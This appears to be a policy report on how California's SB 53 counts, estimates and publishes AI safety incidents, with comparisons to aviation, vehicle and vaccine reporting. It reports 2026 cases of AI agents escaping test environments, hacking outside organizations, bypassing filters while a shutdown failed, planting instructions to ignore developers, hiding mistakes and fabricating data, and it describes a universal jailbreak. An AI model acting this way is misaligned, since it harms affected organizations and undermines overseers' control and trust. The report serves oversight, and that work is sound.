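| Average incidents per year (λ) | Reporting rate (p) | Average reports per year (λp) | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.5% |

The first two rows describe a world with six incidents a year, most of which companies hide, and a world with one incident every two years, which companies always report. A year with no reports is almost equally likely in both. If a legislator initially thought the two worlds equally likely, one year without reports would raise the probability of the safer one from 50% to only about 52%, and three such years in a row would raise it to 57%.

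The third row shows when a year without reports would be reassuring. If Cal OES knew that developers reported 90% of incidents, a year without reports would be strong evidence against a rate of six incidents a year. If it didn't know the reporting rate, a year without reports would rule out very little. Even with an average of three reports a year, there is about a 5% chance of getting none in a given year, and if developers reported only 10% of incidents, that average would mean 30 incidents a year.

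The chance of a zero may be higher than the model's 55%, because companies do not decide about each incident separately. If all six incidents happen at one company, and its lawyers decide just once whether events of that kind qualify, a 10% chance that they decide to report them makes the chance of a zero about 90%.

### Why a higher count may be good news

If Cal OES counts three incidents one year and six the next, the danger may have doubled, developers may have reported a larger share of incidents, or the increase may be due to chance. Incidents could have risen from 30 to 60, with developers reporting 10% each year. The counts would be the same if there were 30 incidents in both years and the reporting rate rose from 10% to 20%. Even if the average stayed at three reports a year, there would be an 8% probability of six or more in any given year.

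Anthropic's count of its own incidents rose in July 2026 because it reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after learning about the Hugging Face breach. The company found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*. The review did not make the models more dangerous, and a company that had never checked would have had a lower count and a worse understanding of its models.

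The count also depends on how much developers use their models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. Anthropic designed these experiments so that the model could complete the task only by escaping, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. At that rate, 10,000 such runs would produce about 150 attempts, and a million would produce about 15,000. Mills's sources said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more.

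A useful summary would give both the number of incidents and the amount of use. Together they give the incident rate, which shows whether a typical run has become safer. The total matters too, because ten times as many failures put people outside the company in more danger, even if the only reason is that there are ten times as many agents.

A change in the law could also change the count. If the Legislature adopts the expert panel's proposal for wider reporting, the number of reported incidents will probably jump in the first year under the new definition. Cal OES could keep the figures comparable by showing how many of those incidents would have qualified under the old definition.

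### Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Analysts can use the same reasoning to estimate the number of incidents from two separate lists.

Suppose that official reports cover 12 incidents in a year, independent researchers record 20, and 4 incidents are on both lists. The official list then contains 4 of the researchers' 20 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is about 60:

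(12 × 20) ÷ 4 = 60

Together the lists contain 28 different incidents, so about 32 are on neither. The calculation also gives an estimated reporting rate of 20%, which readers need to interpret a count of zero. But with so few matches the result is imprecise. Five matches would reduce the estimated total from 60 to 48, and three would increase it to 80.

The method relies on several assumptions:

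- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- Researchers can correctly identify when two entries describe the same incident.
- Being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of inclusion.

AI incidents would probably violate most of these assumptions. If only 10 of the researchers' 20 incidents, including the 4 matches, met California's definition, the estimate would fall from 60 to 30. Dramatic incidents are likely to attract both journalists and official reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If companies instead told the public about minor failures and told only the state about serious ones, too few incidents would match and the estimate would be too high. The method also cannot account for incidents that outsiders cannot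 discover, such as a model deceiving its developer during internal use.

Outsiders could not use the method with only an anonymized total. If Cal OES published only a total of 12, researchers could not tell which of their own 20 incidents were among them. They would know only that the two lists together contained between 20 and 32 different incidents. Cal OES could do the matching itself, using its confidential reports and a public database, and publish the estimate without identifying anyone. Even then, it would need more than one or two official reports a year. With so few, there might be no matches, and the formula would require division by zero and give no estimate.

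### What 2026 revealed by other routes

People learned about many AI incidents in 2026 without an official summary, in some cases because companies chose to disclose them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases OpenAI published in September. An unreleased model had put instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries it wrote for its own later use, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model searched public code for exposed passwords to online services, then fabricated earnings data when it could not find the real figures.

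Several of these cases involved concealment but may not have met the catastrophic-risk condition in California's deception category. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

Other companies disclosed incidents after OpenAI did. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a setup error in a cybersecurity test gave it internet access. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models, was running both companies' tests. Its spokesperson said the Meta episode involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

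An official summary could reveal this kind of connection between companies. If three developers each reported an incident, a bare count would make them look like three separate failures. If Cal OES added that more than one involved the same contractor's test environment, other developers would know to check their own contractors. OpenAI has also described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, so the risk is not limited to one contractor.

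Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that by October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data in its own review. The figure of more than 100 organizations includes only those notified by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It is also not a count of harmful incidents. OpenAI said some organizations might review its agents' activity and decide that the information was meant to be public or that the activity was not worrying.

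Governments and outside researchers revealed other cases. Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office.

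In a November lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had told the public about only 27 of these cases, roughly a third, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The state also says that when it demanded information in September, OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about facts the company had already disclosed and did not provide the requested documents.

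ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the Attorney General's complaint about an "internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. This is an allegation, but it shows how much more he can reveal in a lawsuit than in an annual summary, which is anonymized and could not single out a company in this way.

The totals differ enormously because people were counting different things. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Mills's unnamed sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Their figure covered any step outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts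 and some tests in which companies tried to make models misbehave. Most of these incidents had caused no known harm.

If Cal OES reports zero or two critical safety incidents for the same year, the low figure will reflect a much narrower definition and will not contradict any of these totals. The one-page summary for legislators should explain that definition beside the number, or some readers will take a low count as proof that the events they saw in the news were not serious.

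An official summary could still cover a serious incident at a company that has told the public nothing, because SB 53 applies the same definition to every frontier developer and requires them all to report. The other sources are more limited, since companies choose what to disclose, journalists depend on what they can discover, and the lawsuit concerns one developer.

### What independent databases add

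The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incident monitor collect public information about AI incidents worldwide. The database's editors review cases that people submit, while the OECD monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Both cover far more than frontier models, so their records can include deepfake scams and faulty facial recognition systems as well as escaped agents.

Because both rely heavily on the press, their totals partly measure how much attention journalists pay to AI. They are likely to overrepresent well-known companies and dramatic harms, and to miss events in places with little press coverage. A famous incident can also raise the count by prompting reporters to look for similar ones, as the Hugging Face breach probably did in 2026.

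Databases built from public information also miss undisclosed incidents. They could not have listed Google's incidents in May until the company or someone else revealed them. If California's allegations are correct, 53 of OpenAI's 80 losses of control would have been missing for the same reason.

A growing collection of cases can prove that a type of harm exists without showing whether it is becoming more common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that there is only limited systematic data on how often this happens and how severe it is.

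The databases are more useful than an anonymized summary for studying individual cases because they name companies and link to sources, so readers can check what happened and correct mistakes. They could also provide the second list for a capture–recapture estimate, but someone would first have to remove the many entries that do not fit California's definition.

### What would make a summary informative

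An annual summary is more useful when it reports several facts about each incident together. For example, a summary that gave only the time to detection would make an incident at OpenAI on 20 September look like a success. During training, an internal research model got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it.

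Cal OES could make its summary much more informative by including the following for each type of incident:

- **Amount of use:** The number of runs or hours of operation would let readers calculate a rate. Cal OES could combine developers' figures or give broad ranges to protect trade secrets.
- **Who detected the event:** If victims or outside researchers discover most incidents, developers' monitoring is probably missing others.
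- **Time to detection:** This should be separate from the time taken to stop the model and to tell the victim. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, but that figure alone does not show whether the company was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it.
- **Severity:** A scale should include costs other than deaths and injuries. California alleges that the Hugging Face breach occupied the company's security team for two weeks.
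- **Internal or public model:** Incidents involving internal models can warn of problems before the public has access to them.
- **The safeguard that failed:** Readers should be able to tell whether a filter did not work, a shutdown failed or staff misread a warning. According to California's lawsuit, a monitoring tool detected agents looking for vulnerabilities on 27 June, but OpenAI took this for part of the test and continued.

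SB 53 requires developers to supply only one of these facts, whether the incident was associated with internal use. Some developers may include others in their short description, but Cal OES cannot produce reliable totals if each company chooses different details. It would need to ask all developers for the missing facts, either on its reporting form or during its review.

More detail also makes companies easier to identify. If Cal OES published all six facts together for each incident, readers could often work out which developer was responsible. It could instead publish a separate total for each fact, such as how many incidents outsiders detected and how many involved a failed shutdown. Separate totals would protect companies fairly well in a year with 20 incidents, but readers could still match the facts to a developer in a year with one or two.

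## What can reports from the public add?

People outside an AI company can report things the company has missed or chosen not to report, such as an attack on their own website or a broken promise in a published safety document. They can rarely see how a company uses its models internally. A public channel attracts many mistaken reports, so its usefulness depends heavily on how an agency sorts them.

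### What outsiders can see

Users see a model's outputs, so someone who gets detailed help with a weapon from a chatbot can save the conversation, but they usually cannot tell which safeguard failed or whether the company already knows. Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always ask what happened. When frontier developers release a model, SB 53 requires them to publish a way for people to contact them, but an ordinary contact address would apparently meet this requirement.

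Researchers look for flaws on purpose and can repeat a test until they understand the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests. The institute had early access to the model, which most outside researchers do not get. A test like this shows that a safeguard can fail, but not that anyone has exploited the failure.

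Victims can know about an incident before the developer does, though they may see only its effects and not know the cause. Hugging Face went to the police about an unknown attacker. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned only days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control of the agents.

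Watchdog groups compare what a company has promised with what it does. They can do this just by reading the company's published documents closely, without access to the model.

Almost none of these people can see internal use. Even the figure of more than 80 losses of control in the state's lawsuit comes from OpenAI (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Outsiders noticed some episodes because the agents reached other people's systems, but they would see nothing if a model deceived its monitors without leaving the company's network. Employees can read the logs and hear colleagues argue about whether an event is reportable, which is why SB 53 protects some of them when they come forward.

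Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, an outside group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments. Yet Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written while the bill was before the Legislature, had warned that catching such violations would depend almost entirely on insiders, because legislators had just removed outside audits.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework commits OpenAI not to release a model rated "high" until it has suitable safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026).

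The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, argued that OpenAI had broken this commitment. The framework requires special safeguards at this level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards before release. Releasing the model without them could also violate state law under SB 53.

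The group could make this case from public information. OpenAI had published the framework, Altman had announced the rating himself, and the system card described the safeguards. In the card, OpenAI says it was monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It concedes that this does not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for internal deployment risks.

The card also contains OpenAI's defence, in a note near the end. The company says it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, because readers could take it to require the safeguards for internal use of any model rated "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

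OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also said the company could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

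OpenAI may have sincerely intended the narrower reading. But it announced that reading in the same document as the release, and the duty to follow a framework would mean little if companies could routinely resolve doubts in their own favour when they release a model. OpenAI's own card also weakens the factual defence. In it, OpenAI says that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This evidence is not conclusive, because the centre's experts were using the model and the card does not say how much they guided it. Still, OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, and it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

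Even if the framework did require the safeguards, it would be hard to say how much OpenAI had to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the framework's standard as vague because it mainly requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

No regulator or court has publicly decided whether OpenAI violated the law. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan mentions no formal filing by the Midas Project, and Cal OES's portal would have been the wrong place for one, because breaching a framework is not in itself a critical safety incident. SB 53 gives watchdogs no dedicated channel for this kind of complaint. They can write to the Attorney General, but the state does not have to count their complaints in either of its annual summaries.

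The Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI instead relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, though it alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

By then the Midas Project had made further allegations that are easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, promising to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, mentioned no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and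 that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four risks.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments done under its framework when it releases a new model. So if OpenAI assessed loss of control as promised, it should have published a summary, and if it did not do the assessment, it appears to have broken its framework. An official could check much of this in an afternoon, whereas assessing the February complaint requires judging what OpenAI meant and what its model could do.

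### Finding ten real tips among 5,000

Most members of the public will not send a carefully sourced argument. Suppose that Cal OES receives 5,000 tips in a year and that 10 describe real critical safety incidents. Its screening method catches 90% of the real tips and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Real tips flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Other tips flagged: 4,990 × 0.05 = 249.5
- Total flagged: about 259, of which 9 are real, or 3.5%

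A method that sounds accurate therefore still flags about 28 mistaken tips for every real one, because mistaken tips far outnumber real ones among all the tips received. If each flagged tip takes an hour to check, checking them all would take one person more than six weeks.

The table shows how other measures would change the result under three assumptions. Merging duplicates removes 40% of the mistaken tips. Requiring evidence stops 80% of them but also discourages one person from reporting a real incident. The second screening is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's.

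| Method | Real tips flagged | Other tips flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screening | 9 | 250 | 3.5% |
| Merge duplicates, then screen | 9 | 150 | 5.7% |
| Require evidence, then screen | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Screen twice | 8.1 | 12.5 | 39% |
| All of these measures | 7.3 | 1.5 | 83% |
| One screening, with 45,000 machine-written false tips added | 9 | 2,500 | 0.4% |
| Two screenings, with the same false tips added | 8.1 | 125 | 6% |

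A second screening helps most, but only if it can catch the first one's mistakes. If half of the mistaken tips that passed the first screening also passed the second, only about 6% of the remaining tips would be real. Two AI models with similar training might well make the same mistakes. It would be better for software to do the first screening and a person to check the tips that pass against other records.

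Each filter also rejects some real tips. With all the measures in place, investigators would have fewer than nine tips to read, but they would miss nearly three of the ten incidents. Cal OES could limit this loss by checking a random sample of the rejected tips, which would also show whether its screening works as well as it believes.

Merging duplicate tips can hide independent corroboration. Two website owners who separately describe the same intrusion make each other's accounts more credible, whereas twenty people repeating the same news story add no evidence. Software should therefore group similar tips but record how many there are and keep the details of each.

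Even OpenAI has had trouble building a filter that catches most risky content without raising many false alarms. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, a fast classifier picks out content related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges how dangerous it is. On a deliberately difficult test that does not represent ordinary traffic, the second model caught 88.8% of the risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI says false alarms create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the discovery of malicious users.

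Machine-written false tips would make this worse. Adding 45,000 of them to the hypothetical portal would increase the checking time for one screening from about six weeks to more than a year. Senders could also fabricate screenshots and logs, so requiring an attachment would not stop them for long. Evidence that an official can verify elsewhere is much harder to fake. For example, DseWiki's public edit history would have let Cal OES confirm the strange edits without trusting the person who reported them.

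### Complaints about cars, investments and vaccines

Other US agencies have spent decades sorting public reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lets vehicle owners report suspected defects and uses these complaints to decide what to investigate. It received more than 75,000 in 2014. In *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that a single employee read all the complaints first and passed about one in ten on to more specialized staff. Owners often named the wrong part of the car, and the agency had given them little guidance on what to include.

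The audit followed NHTSA's failure to identify a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. NHTSA had considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times, and its staff had overlooked a state trooper's report that pointed to the switch. More complaints alone would not have been enough, because the agency already had useful evidence and needed people with the time and training to connect it. Cal OES could have the same problem if its portal receives many reports and only a few skilled people read them.

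The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, attracts a different mix of reports because it pays for good ones. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received 24,980 tips and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. Two people sent over 14,000 of those tips, more than half the total, which is a strong reason to detect repeat senders.

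SB 53 offers no reward to a researcher or victim who reports an AI incident. Rewards would encourage people with inside knowledge to come forward, but they would also attract speculative claims. The SEC can afford to pay rewards because its successful cases bring in large fines, while SB 53's penalties are far smaller.

Vaccine safety reporting is probably the closest parallel to public reporting of rare AI incidents. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run, accepts reports from anyone about health problems after a vaccination, without requiring proof that the vaccine caused them. In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led officials to suspend their recommendation of RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Later studies confirmed a risk of roughly one case in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the product. In April 2021,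 officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses.

The RotaShield case also shows how publicity can increase the number of reports. VAERS had about 100 confirmed cases of the obstruction by the end of 1999, many of them reported only after the July announcement. Reports rose because doctors and parents had learned what to look for and where to report it, not because the vaccine had become more dangerous. California could see a similar jump in tips after a widely reported AI incident.

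VAERS works because investigators treat its reports as a starting point. They obtain medical records and compare the number of cases with the number expected without the vaccine. People who treat the raw reports as proof can reach badly wrong conclusions. Wei and Heim say that letting the public report to regulators has been shown to improve product safety, but for this they cite only a 2004 paper by Geier and Geier. That year, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, found that other vaccine studies by these researchers had such serious flaws that their results were uninterpretable. RotaShield is better evidence, but a single success does not show how much public reporting improves safety on average.

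AI agencies lack much of what made that success possible. Vaccine researchers know roughly how many doses people have received and can compare vaccinated with unvaccinated patients. Cal OES does not know how many times developers have run their models, and the operator of an attacked website cannot supply the developer's logs. Cal OES would often have to ask the developer, which does not have to answer.

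### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

A researcher may discover a dangerous flaw that has not caused an incident. Wei and Heim distinguish flaws, which are conditions in a system that could lead to harm, from incidents, which are events. A jailbreak that nobody has misused is a flaw, so it would not ordinarily qualify as a critical safety incident in California.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate way of handling such discoveries, based on how software companies deal with security bugs. Researchers would submit a standard report giving the system's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect people who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect. Sharing reports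 this way is especially useful for AI because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who contacts only one developer leaves the rest unaware.

The promise of protection matters because testers may break a company's terms of service or risk a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it may not cover tests for problems outside security, such as discrimination. In 2024, US copyright officials rejected a request to exempt AI safety testing from a ban on getting around digital locks. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover outside testers either.

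According to its system card, OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that its monitoring associates with malicious activity. The company acknowledges that this monitoring will probably flag some valuable uses, so a researcher could lose access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved users do security testing after verifying their identity. This helps many defenders, but it makes critics of the company depend on its permission. Legal protection for testers that applied to all developers would preserve more independence, if it required them to avoid harming users and to give companies time to fix serious flaws.

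### Is a public channel worth the noise?

A public channel may produce mostly noise, which is a good reason to let Cal OES choose which public reports to review. The EU instead limits who can complain about the developers of general-purpose models, which reduces the burden but also shuts out most victims.

A few public reports can be worth the trouble because no company would have filed them. A developer cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and it may not have to report one it has noticed, as KQED concluded about the Hugging Face breach. A victim can still alert the state. Companies also will not normally report that they have broken their own frameworks.

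On the hypothetical figures, one person could check every flagged tip in less than seven weeks and find nine of the ten real incidents. That time would be well spent if even one warning allowed the state to prevent a serious attack, but poorly spent if developers had already reported all nine. Cal OES could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how often public tips contain information that no developer has supplied.

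### What a usable form needs

The quality of reports depends partly on what an agency asks for. When OpenAI had expert testers look for dangerous content that its monitor had failed to block, they submitted 279 reports, and specialists confirmed 132, or 47%. These testers knew the rules and had a specific task, so the public will not do nearly as well, though clear instructions can narrow the gap.

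Cal OES has to request the four items in the statute, including the reasons an incident qualifies. It could make that item much easier by turning the legal definition into plain questions about whether anyone was hurt, whether a model acted without permission and whether it seemed to hide what it was doing. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer. A useful form would also ask:

- what the person saw, and what they are only inferring
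- when it happened and whether it is still happening
- which model or company was involved, if known, and how the person knows
- what records they have, such as conversations, server logs or web addresses
- whether they have told the developer, and what it replied
- how officials can reach them with questions

If someone answers that the incident is continuing, the report should go directly to a person. Contact details should be optional because some people will fear retaliation, but a secure inbox would let officials question even anonymous senders. Follow-up can also expose false reports. A doctor named James Laidler once tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, which stayed in the database until a staff member contacted him and he agreed to have it removed.

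Cal OES tells people they can report confidentially, but not what evidence to keep or whether they will receive a reply. An automatic acknowledgement with a reference number would cost little and let people add evidence later. Without revealing a developer's secrets, the agency could then tell each person whether it had read the report, merged it with another, found that it did not qualify or passed it on.

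SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff monthly updates on concerns they raise through internal channels, but it does not entitle members of the public to know whether anyone has read their reports. A moderator who spends an evening copying log entries into the portal and hears nothing may not report again, and may assume that the state is already dealing with the problem.

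## How much should stay confidential, and what does secrecy cost?

Experience in other industries supports keeping confidential the name of the person who reports an incident and any detail that would help an attacker. It offers much less support for withholding the account of what went wrong, which aviation and road safety agencies routinely publish. SB 53 does not make this distinction and exempts every incident report in full from California's public records law.

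### Why an agency might keep reports secret

People are more open with someone who cannot punish them. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court, though the survey measured only what physicians expected to do.

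Frontier developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. An honest account of how agents got past a monitor may reveal how a company trains its models, what it tests them for and what it plans to release. If an agency published every account in full, a cautious company would write as little as the law allowed, which under SB 53 is only a short statement.

Some details are dangerous to publish, since a report that explains exactly how agents escaped could help someone repeat the escape. Software companies usually fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. Wei and Heim warn that this may be harder for AI developers, who can often patch a security hole but may struggle to remove a dangerous tendency from a model. The details could then stay dangerous for as long as anyone uses the model.

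Incident records may also contain users' private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names or combine records, citing research on attacks that undo these protections.

### Why it might publish them

Outsiders may understand an incident better than the agency that receives the report. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful questions came from academics, online sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. These people asked how hard the test environment was to escape, and whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating. No state agency could hire them all, and they could help only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had described the breach publicly.

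Publication also helps people distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm that the least responsible one causes. If he is right, secrecy mainly benefits careless companies, because careful ones share the blame.

Attackers may already know about a weakness that a company keeps secret. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told the same outlet that when companies conceal a breach, the hackers are the only ones who know about it. His point applies best to flaws that someone has already exploited, and is a poor reason to publish a flaw that only the developer has found.

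Secrecy can also protect the agency itself. Wei and Heim say regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. If an agency publishes almost nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it overlooked a warning.

### Aviation: hide the pilot and publish the story

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

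The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA recognized that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to collect the reports.

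Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything that seemed unsafe, even if nothing happened. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original. Selected reports go into a database that anyone can search.

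The FAA encourages reporting by giving up some of its power to punish. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
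- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These conditions make the protection narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers a pilot who misreads a chart and lands safely, but not one who crashes. The arrangement lets the FAA learn about near misses it would otherwise rarely hear about, while still allowing it to punish the conduct that most deserves it.

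NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports, with over 10,000 now arriving in a typical month. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed the same holding pattern turning in different directions.

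NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that the agency does not verify reports, and because filing is voluntary, the number of reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs. NASA also has no power to make an airport or the FAA fix anything.

A January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport showed how serious that last limit can be. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, then found 15,214 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near the airport. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time.

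Confidential reporting had produced thousands of warnings, but the agency that received them did not see the pattern. An investigator told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an article about the January 2026 hearing, reports that she also said air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad.

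Publishing the warnings might have helped an outsider see the danger, but that is far from certain. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about known danger areas and that the FAA did not act on their recommendations. Publication could have added pressure from passengers, journalists and Congress to the warnings the agency already had.

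### Road safety: publish the company's name

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, takes nearly the opposite approach to automated vehicles. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named companies, currently 106, to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving systems and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

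NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) makes it hard for a company to delay reporting a crash by investigating slowly. A company has "notice" of a crash when it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. It must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send anyone to hospital, within five days of notice. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

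NHTSA removes personal information from the reports and publishes them every month with the company's name, the vehicle's model, the month of the crash and a description of it. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description. NHTSA told companies that it would not keep the rest confidential, because police reports and crash databases already make that kind of information widely available.

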